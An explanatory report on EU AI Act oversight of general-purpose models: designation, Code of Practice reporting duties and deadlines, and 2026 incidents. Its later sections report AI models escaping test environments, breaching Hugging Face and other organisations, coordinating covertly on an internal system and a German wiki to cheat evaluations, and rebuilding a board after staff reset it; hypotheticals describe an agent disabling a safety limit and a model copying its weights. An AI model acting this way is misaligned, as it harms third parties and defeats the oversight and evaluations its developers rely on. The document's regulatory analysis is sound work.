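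ESM3 works on proteins much as a language model works on text. It represents a protein's sequence of amino acids, its three-dimensional structure and its biological function as tokens. A user supplies some of this information, and the model predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins and compare thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. It comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. The smallest is free to download, while the larger two are available only through an interface with safety filters.

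The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. Modest help at several steps can add up. If an attacker's chance of success at each of four independent steps rose from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all four would roughly double, from about 6% to 13%. These percentages are illustrative, because the paper rates the steps by subjective judgement, not measurement. It also acknowledges that obtaining materials and laboratory access remains a serious obstacle. Researchers disagree about how much biological tools contribute to real attacks, and some of those the paper cites think current tools add little.

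#### The language test

The main obstacle is the language requirement in the guidelines' rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The European Commission included it because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other type of output gives models such a wide range of capabilities. ESM3 produces amino-acid sequences and atomic coordinates, so it doesn't meet the requirement if "language" means human language. The paper notes that the requirement could also exempt other biological models, including AlphaFold and RFdiffusion.

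Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Act itself supports a broader reading. According to Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning patterns without human labels), should count as general. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, which suggests that legislators had biological risks in mind. The example isn't conclusive, because it could equally refer to a language model that also reads and writes protein sequences.

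The paper proposes four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing law.
- It could revise the guidelines to drop the language requirement, or to include models that perform many tasks within one specialised field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a model that is not general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

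The authors see designation as the easiest short-term step and would combine it with a revision of the guidelines.

#### Objections to designating ESM3

Under the guidelines, a model that misses the rule of thumb may exceptionally still be general-purpose, a possibility the paper does not discuss. The Commission could use this exception to designate ESM3 without first revising the guidelines, but it would have to show that designing proteins, predicting their structure and identifying their function are distinct tasks in the Act's sense. A biologist might well consider them distinct, but a court could find that they are all protein modelling and that the word "general" must exclude some models.

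The paper's compute figure also seems to be wrong. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which would be well above the threshold for general-purpose models. But that version has 1.4 billion parameters, and the paper says it was trained on 771 billion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9), or about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the threshold. The same calculation for the 98-billion-parameter version gives about 4.5 × 10^23, so the published figure probably belongs to that version. This weakens the case for designation, because the version that anyone can download and misuse would fail the compute test as well as the language test, while the version that probably passes the compute test is behind safety filters.

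Even if ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model, the Commission could designate it only if its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. ESM3 is among the best models at designing proteins, but it cannot write software or hold a conversation. Annex XIII mentions state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of input and output, which implies that the Commission may compare a model with others of its kind. That would help the case for designating ESM3.

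Designating ESM3 would also achieve little in the near term, because the model dates from 2024 and the August 2027 deadline for older models presumably applies to it. Copies of the small version that people have already downloaded cannot be recalled, whatever safeguards are added later. Revising the guidelines would do more for early warning, because it would affect the next protein model before its release.

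An efficiently trained language model, such as DeepSeek's R1, would be a much easier case. The Commission would not have to interpret any definition broadly, and could concentrate on whether the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models at the time of the decision.

### How early can designation come?

The Commission can designate a model before it causes harm, because the definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects and most of the criteria in Annex XIII concern facts that exist before a model has any users. However, the provider of a model below the threshold has no duty to announce it. Qualified alerts are meant to add to the Office's own monitoring, according to *Recital 113* (DATUREX). But outside experts will usually learn what an unannounced model can do only after its release.

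Designation is therefore likely to come after release, though it may still come before serious harm. How much harm it can prevent depends on how the provider distributes the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or restrict access once the additional duties apply. If it has published the weights, it can do little about existing copies, and designation mainly confirms the risk they already pose.

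Designating a model can give earlier warning about its later versions. A provider's upgrades count as the same model, so the duties cover future upgrades, and the provider must assess their risks as it builds them. A successor trained from scratch is not covered, so if it also stays below the threshold, the Commission has to discover it and designate it separately.

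## What must providers report, and how fast?

A provider that follows the Code of Practice sends the AI Office four kinds of document over a model's life: a safety framework, a report on the model at release, updates to that report, and reports of serious incidents. The first three concern what a model might do, while incident reports describe harm that has already happened. The AI Act itself requires only the incident reports. The rest are commitments in the Code's safety and security chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), so a provider that has not signed the chapter does not have to send them.

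### The safety framework

A safety framework describes how a company manages the systemic risks of all the models it is developing, selling or using. For each risk, the company defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and describes the safeguards each would require. A tier for cyber offence might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The framework must also explain when the company will run quick tests during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and whether governments or other outsiders influence that decision.

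The company must also describe who is responsible for each part of managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. Under the Code, the owners of a risk also manage the response to serious incidents, so the Office can find out in advance which executives should respond to one.

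The most direct early warning in the framework is the company's forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The company must make this forecast for every risk with tiers and explain its assumptions. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Companies must define tiers for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Office could therefore learn a year ahead that a company expects its models to become much more useful to someone building a biological weapon. But each company defines its own tiers, so the Office cannot easily compare companies' forecasts. The Code also treats information about future developments as subject to change.

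A company must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the Office an unredacted copy. The company must reassess the framework every 12 months after the model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think that it isn't following the framework or that the framework is no longer adequate. The Code does not require the Office to approve the framework.

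### The model report

The framework covers the whole company, while a Safety and Security Model Report covers one model or several closely related ones. The company must use the report to justify its judgement that the model's risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For example, if a company considers a model safe because the model cannot carry out a cyberattack without expert help, the Office knows to watch for signs that it can.

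The report also contains:

- the results of all evaluations relevant to the model's systemic risks, and how the company conducted them
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their known limitations
- any available reports by independent evaluators
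- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ

The Office can use the samples to check the company's interpretation against what the model did, and it can ask for many more. The company must also report developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a new way of improving capabilities or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

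The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market, and the Code does not give the Office a period to read it before release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, or about three weeks after release. In that case it must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in risk, but it can leave the evaluation results for the full report. The Office may therefore not see detailed evidence of a dangerous capability until the public has been using the model for weeks.

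### Updates after release

A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, new uses, better evaluation methods, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. In a near miss, a serious incident could have happened but did not.

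The deadline depends on why the company is updating the report. If the company plans to change the model, for instance by giving it access to new tools, it must finish the assessment and the update before making the change available. If the risk changes for another reason, the company need only complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days after completing its internal approvals to send the update to the Office, so a slow approval process delays the Office's copy.

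For its most capable models on the market, the company must provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. Six months is long compared with the pace at which leading models are released, but the company must also report material changes between updates.

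### What counts as a serious incident?

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, along with possible corrective measures. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* combines this duty with the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

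- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition of a serious incident is broad in some ways. Systemic risk concerns harm at scale, but a single death can count as a serious incident, even if the model contributed only indirectly. If a user killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that encouraged him, the provider would probably have to report it. A breach of fundamental rights does not have to be serious to count. A company with hundreds of millions of users could therefore face many borderline cases, and the Office would learn little about the gravest risks from most of them.

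The text also leaves room for dispute. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), notes that the Act does not separately define "incident". The law firm Latham & Watkins listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

Another difficulty is that the definition refers to an AI *system*, while the duty falls on the provider of a *model*. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A provider might therefore argue that it need not report a failure in a customer's product. The better reading is in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, under which the provider should report when "the development or use of the model"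 causes a serious incident. That would include use inside another company's product. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that its developer never releases.

### The deadlines in the Code

The Act does not specify how many days "without undue delay" allows, but the Code sets a deadline for each type of harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
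|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. Even without proof, the provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The deadlines are presumably in calendar days, because the Code specifies business days elsewhere. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances, which it does not define.

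The Code specifically lists the exfiltration of a model's weights, meaning their transfer out of secure storage, as a reportable breach. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), covers four harms and does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over other readings of the same terms, so a signatory whose weights were stolen but not yet used could argue that the theft is reportable only if it leads to one of those harms. The argument is weak because the Code lists exfiltration explicitly, and the theft might also count as serious harm to the company's property.

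The first report must include the incident's dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The provider must also describe its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It can report the root cause later, along with any related patterns it has found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. If it does not yet have some of the required information, it must say so in the report.

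The provider must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for these measures, so in a difficult case the provider could be sending intermediate reports for a year. If similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the provider may cover them together, as long as it meets the deadline for the earliest. It must keep its records for at least five years.

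Under the Code, the provider must also look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It considers other methods, such as user feedback and rewards for finding flaws. It must tell users and companies that build on the model how to report problems to it or directly to the authorities. These measures matter because the reporting deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of an incident.

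### What binds a provider that did not sign?

Article 55 still requires providers that have not signed the Code's safety chapter, such as Meta, to report serious incidents without undue delay and to show that they comply by other adequate means. But these providers have not committed to report within the Code's deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, send updates every four weeks, or produce a safety framework or model report. The Office can request their technical documentation, but it has to know what to ask for and when.

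*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) considers the missing deadline a serious defect. It argues that an incident-reporting duty needs four elements, including a reporting period, and cannot be enforced in practice if any of them is missing. This seems too strong, because authorities and courts can decide in each case whether a delay was undue. The Commission could also judge delays against the Code. A company that took two months to report a death would have to explain why its competitors could commit to ten days. Without a fixed deadline, though, a company could spend the first weeks of an emergency arguing about whether it was late.

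The Code's deadlines are not legally binding, even on signatories. A signatory that reports a cyberattack on day seven, when the Code allows five days, has broken its commitment, but the Commission would still have to show that the delay was undue under the Act. This is much easier to show for a signatory, because it has already accepted that five days is normally enough.

### The Commission's template

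The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, three months after the duty began to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields follow the Code's list of required information, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). The Commission expected the form to make reports more consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

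The Commission also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is meant to encourage companies to report early, when they know little and a lawyer might advise them to wait. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compared this principle to the EU's rules on personal data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty. But the firm doubted whether the principle would hold in practice. A report can still contain facts that the Commission would need to prove a violation.

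The law firm also found that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The flaw is small, but an official comparing reports from several companies would need to know whether a missing root cause meant that the company was still investigating or had stopped.

### The separate rules for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act sets separate incident rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The definition of a serious incident is the same, but the provider of the finished system must report it, normally to the national authority where the incident occurred. The Act itself sets the deadlines at 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The Code sets the same deadlines for the same harms and adds a 5-day deadline for cybersecurity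 breaches.

The European Commission sees Article 73 as a way to spot risks early and respond to them fast, while holding companies accountable and giving the public more confidence in AI. In September 2025, it published draft guidance and a separate form for reports under the article. The law firm Freshfields noted that the guidance does not cover the reporting duty for systemic-risk models. Providers of those models therefore cannot rely on the guidance's explanations of terms such as "serious harm", although the Commission would struggle to justify giving the same words a different meaning.

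The AI Omnibus delayed these duties along with the other rules for high-risk systems and changed who receives some of the reports. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a defined class of providers will report directly to the AI Office, with the same deadlines. These providers appear to be the companies whose systems the Office now supervises itself.

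One event can fall under both regimes. If a hospital's high-risk diagnostic system gave fatal advice because of a flaw in the underlying model, the system's maker would report to the national authority, and the model's provider would report to the AI Office. The provider might learn of the death only from the system's maker.

### An incident from start to finish

Suppose a city's water company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. The agent runs on a systemic-risk model from a provider that has signed the Code. The agent switches off a safety limit that it has mistaken for a fault, and the pumps run dry and burn out. Part of the city loses running water, and the company has to replace the pumps. Engineers first suspect an electrical failure and take six days to find the agent's logs.

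| Day | What happens | What the provider has told the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pumps fail | Nothing |
| 6 | The water company sends the logs to the provider, which recognises its model's involvement | Nothing |
| 8 | First report due | The dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, and the provider's response and recommendations |
| 36 | First intermediate report due | The findings so far, such as the instruction that the agent misread |
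| 64 | Second intermediate report due | Further findings, such as why a safeguard failed |
| 70 | The provider finishes its corrective measures, which resolves the incident | Nothing new |
| 130 | Final report due | The full root cause, with the model's inputs and outputs, and any related patterns in its monitoring |

The Office may not learn of the model's role until day 8, even though the provider has met every deadline. It could find out sooner if the provider reported as soon as it saw the logs, or if the water company contacted the Office directly. The water company would probably have to alert national authorities within a day under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. National officials would then learn of the pump failure about a week before the AI Office learned that an AI model was involved.

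The first report can still prevent further harm, because other water companies may use agents built on the same model. By day 8 the Office knows the chain of events and can ask whether the provider has warned those companies.

Suppose the provider then searches its records and finds that agents at three other companies had switched off similar limits in the previous two months, but employees noticed and switched them back on. The provider must report this pattern, but the Office may not read about it until the final report on day 130. If the provider had noticed these near misses when they occurred and concluded that they undermined its safety case, it would have had to update its model report, and the Office could have learned of the problem before the pumps failed.

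### Alarming behaviour that harms no one

However alarming an event is, it is a serious incident under the Act only if it leads to one of the listed harms. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server, the provider has five days to report the breach under the Code. If a firewall blocks the attempt, there is probably no breach and no serious incident, even though the model has shown the same tendency.

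The Code covers the blocked attempt indirectly, as a near miss that the provider should consider and that can require it to update its model report and reassess its framework. But the provider decides whether the attempt undermines its safety case, and then has a "reasonable" time to complete the update. If it decides that the attempt does not undermine the case, the Office may learn of it in the next six-monthly report, or not at all. A company that has not signed the Code has no duty to report the attempt unless the Office asks.

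The gap took on practical importance in September 2026, when the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had taken over a disused German wiki. TNW observed in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that a model's unintended behaviour has no obvious reporting deadline if it causes no concrete harm. Asked about the filing, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they intend to take. His answer concerns the quality of reports and does not settle whether companies must report misbehaviour that causes no harm.

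According to a recital on incident reporting in the Code, information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the provider learns of the harm. Signatories therefore recognise that they need to keep track of relevant information beforehand. These records help investigators reconstruct what happened, but the provider can keep them to itself until there is an incident to report.

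Other industries treat near misses as evidence. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international aviation rules, which require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Under the Basel II rules, banks use data on near misses to manage operational risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, has six indicators for incident reporting, one of which is explicit coverage of near misses and precursors of major risks. The AI Act's reporting duty would not meet that standard, and the Code meets it only in part.

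There is a reasonable case against extending the duty to all near misses. In aviation, two aircraft passing too close to each other is a recognisable event. Under the Code's definition, a near miss could include every case in which a user bypassed a model's safeguards and obtained dangerous instructions but did nothing with them. The Office could receive thousands of such reports and overlook the important ones. A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It could cover specific events, such as a model's attempts, successful or not, to copy its weights, disable monitoring or gain unauthorised access to systems. Providers could report the more common cases as monthly totals, which would show the Office whether they were increasing.

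## Did the duty to report cover the incidents of summer 2026?

Between July and September 2026, the public learned of three incidents in which AI models interfered with outside organisations or websites during their developers' tests. OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, a model from Anthropic gained access to three organisations, and OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki. Article 55's duty to report serious incidents probably covered the Hugging Face breach, because one of the models involved is a commercial product available in the EU. It may have covered the Anthropic case, but probably not the wiki takeover, since nobody has shown that the agents did serious harm there. Lawyers dispute whether the duty covered even the Hugging Face breach, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release.

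### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the first half of July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in a closed environment with limited internet access. According to OpenAI's account, which DW quoted, the models found a way onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to help them solve the test.

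GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released took part. According to an unsigned news report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, they were in Hugging Face's systems for about four days and took more than 17,600 automated actions. The OECD incident monitor's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists four other platforms that the models breached.

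Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to the police, but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 21 July, OpenAI identified the models involved as its own (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

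OpenAI knew before the breach that its models were coordinating in unintended ways, though perhaps not that they might attack another company. Two of its employees described what had happened in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, summarises the talk. Copies of the models had been using one of OpenAI's internal systems as a message board, where they shared ways around the restrictions of their tests. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and staff found the board only after about two months, when the unusual traffic contributed to an outage. They reset it and closed the gaps that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The sharing resumed and eventually led to the breach.

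The AI Office apparently heard of the breach before the public knew of OpenAI's part in it. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission directly, before their incidents became public. For OpenAI, that means by 21 July, and by then Hugging Face had already contained the attack.

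It is less clear whether OpenAI had to tell the Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, treats OpenAI's notice as a report under the Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also consider the incident reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. Küsters sees no clear reporting channel for such a case. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it found the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient.

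These accounts can all be true. A company can file an incident report, voluntarily hand over further documents, and still deny that it had to do either. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had good reason to file one even if its lawyers thought the law did not require it. OpenAI's report of the breach therefore doesn't show that it was obliged to make one.

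### Anthropic's three organisations

Much less is known about the second case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The case was public by 31 July, when the Commission official commented on both companies.

Press coverage of the EU's response does not make clear when the breaches happened, who noticed them first or how long Anthropic knew before disclosing them. If the official is right, the AI Office heard about the breaches before the public did. But Anthropic could have informed the Commission directly through anything from a formal incident report to a phone call during the regular dialogue between the Office and providers. No public statement identifies the provision under which Anthropic informed the Commission.

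### The German wiki

The third case, which was the first to begin, involved DseWiki, a largely dormant German website about programming. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents used the site as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the evaluations OpenAI was giving them. Accounts of the scale and dates differ somewhat. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave more than 15,000 edits between May and June. TNW later gave roughly 18,000 posts over two months and placed the incident in spring. OpenAI's agents may also have used other sites, since a Reuters report in The Star, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), refers to "wiki sites" in the plural.

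Outside researchers found the posts in late August, and Reuters broke the story on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had already known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. According to another Reuters report, carried by The Express Tribune as *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI kept the wiki secret while it was dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face. That suggests it knew by August at the latest.

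After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

#### Did OpenAI report it?

News reports conflict on whether the AI Office received an incident report about the wiki. Nolan and TNW both reported that the Commission confirmed to journalists on 7 September that it had one, but would not say when it had arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack but not the wiki.

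The contradiction may come from a single set of remarks. TNW quotes the spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Euractiv bases its claim that OpenAI did not report the wiki on its own earlier article about the same warning. Regnier may have been speaking about reports in general, or about the one on Hugging Face, and some journalists may have taken him to mean the wiki. Euractiv covers EU institutions closely and its account is later, but the Commission does not appear to have publicly corrected TNW's. Even if OpenAI did report the wiki, it has not said under which provision.

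Euractiv described another incident that OpenAI had not formally reported. Independent security researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly and reporting only the most serious cases.

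### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act any research, testing or development activity on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Küsters relies on Article 2(8) to argue that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters adds that Article 55 binds only providers of models on the market.

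Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made the same case to Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests.

The argument is strong for a model that nobody outside the company can use. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, so a laboratory that had never released one would have no duties under Article 55, however dangerous its experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell systemic-risk models, so their position is different. The Commission and those who agree with it can argue in several ways that the Act covers the incidents, and some of these arguments fit the text much better than others.

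#### One of the models was already for sale

The best argument that the duty applied concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol is a released product available in Europe, and that its provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 2(8) exempts tests "prior to" a model's release, so if OpenAI had already released Sol in the EU when the test began, the exemption did not apply to Sol.

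OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, as it has already said, according to TNW. But the Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system indirectly leads to, so Sol would not have to be the main cause. OpenAI could also argue that it had loosened Sol's safety restrictions for the test, so the version that escaped was not the one it sold. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, under which everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run counts as the same model.

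The same rule could extend the duty to report to the unreleased model. If OpenAI built it on the same pre-training run as Sol, the guidelines would treat it as a version of a model that was already on the market. OpenAI has not said whether it did. Even if it did, a court might reject this use of the rule. The rule lets a provider keep one set of documents for a family of related models, and treating a model as released when no customer has ever had access to it goes much further.

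For Anthropic the same questions arise, but the answers depend on which Claude model was involved and whether customers could already use it.

#### Duties over a model's whole life

A second argument is that providers' duties begin during development. Article 55(1)(b) requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of its models, as well as from their release and use. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to doing this throughout a model's lifecycle and to continuing development only if they judge the model's risks acceptable. Article 52 also supports this argument, because its duty to notify the Commission before release would make little sense if Article 2(8) removed every duty until release.

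These provisions show that Article 2(8) cannot be as absolute as Scannell suggests, at least for models that a company intends to sell. But they support a duty to assess risks more clearly than a duty to report incidents, because Article 55(1)(c), on reporting, does not mention development. Recital 115 does mention it, which helps the Commission, but recitals only guide how EU law is interpreted and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

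The argument is also weaker for a pure research model that its developer never means to release. Under the guidelines, companies should notify the Commission early because the model will later reach the market.

The Commission may be turning to the duty to assess risks for this reason. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them in December or January. According to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that basis, the Commission would not have to prove that a serious incident had occurred, and could rely on the one part of Article 55(1) that expressly mentions development. But such a decision would not settle whether companies must report incidents in testing.

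#### Real-world testing

Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains subject to the Act. This exception might seem to apply, since the models reached real companies over the internet.

The exception for real-world testing fits this case poorly. The Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to collect reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI had set up a closed test. It did not choose to try out its models on Hugging Face, and a company can hardly conduct a test it does not know is taking place. The exception would apply more plausibly if a developer had deliberately given experimental agents access to the open internet, although the definition would still refer to finished systems, not models.

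#### The escape itself

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the AI Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as it did in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reports that the breach also affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains well why the law *should* apply. Laboratory work is exempt because its effects normally stay in the laboratory, and that reason no longer holds once a model is inside another company's servers. One can also read the exemption to match this purpose, since it covers testing "activity" and breaking into another company's systems is arguably not testing.

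But the end of an exemption does not by itself create a duty. The Act must also apply on some other ground, which for a general-purpose model is normally that it has been placed on the market. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The Act's text supports this criticism, because both putting into service and placing on the market involve supply, and OpenAI did not supply the unreleased model to anyone. The Commission's argument is therefore strongest when it also relies on Sol, which was a product, or on the duty to assess risks from development.

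### Models that companies use internally

A company may use a model every day without releasing it, so that the model is neither a laboratory experiment nor a product. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) examines whether the Act covers such use and calls the question open. The question matters for early warning because companies can use their most capable models for a long time before anyone outside sees them. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Companies may also use internal models to design and train the next generation.

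Pistillo identifies four routes by which the Act could reach a system in internal use: the company could be

- putting the system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union"
- placing it on the market
- a deployer, meaning a user of AI in its professional activity, that is based in the EU
- producing output that someone uses in the EU.

Two exemptions limit these routes. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses for the *sole* purpose of scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes work done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reconciles the provisions by reading the Act to exclude research and testing before a company starts using a model internally, and to apply after that unless the only purpose is scientific research.

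On this reading, whether the exemption covered the unreleased OpenAI model would depend on what else OpenAI was doing with it in July. If staff were already using it to write software for ChatGPT, it would be hard to describe its sole purpose as scientific. If OpenAI had only just trained it and was measuring its abilities for the first time, the test would be exempt.

Under this reading, the exemption would cover the period when an escape may be most likely, because companies often run their most dangerous tests when a model is new and they do not yet know what it can do. The reading also leaves a legal gap, because all four of Pistillo's routes concern AI *systems*, while Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose *models*. An internal system could therefore come under the Act without its model coming under the duty to report.

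The Commission's guidelines partly close that gap, because they count some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market. One such use is in a process essential to a company's services, which might include relying on an unreleased model to build its products. The Commission has not said publicly whether it thinks OpenAI's use of its model qualified.

### Were the incidents serious enough?

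Even if Article 55 applied, OpenAI and Anthropic had to report only *serious* incidents, those that led to one of the harms listed in the Act. The Hugging Face breach does not easily fit the list. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure in the legal sense, disruption of which must also be irreversible to count. Repairing the damage may have been expensive enough to count as serious harm to property. If the models read personal data, they might also have caused a breach of EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The evidence conflicts, as one entry in the OECD's monitor reports that the intruders took data and another, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), reports that they stole no customer data.

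The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, is clearer because it lists cyberattacks among the incidents to report. The Code cannot extend the Act, but a company that promised to report cyberattacks would find it awkward to argue that a four-day intrusion by its own models was too minor. The same applies to Anthropic's access to three organisations, although too little is public to judge how serious those breaches were.

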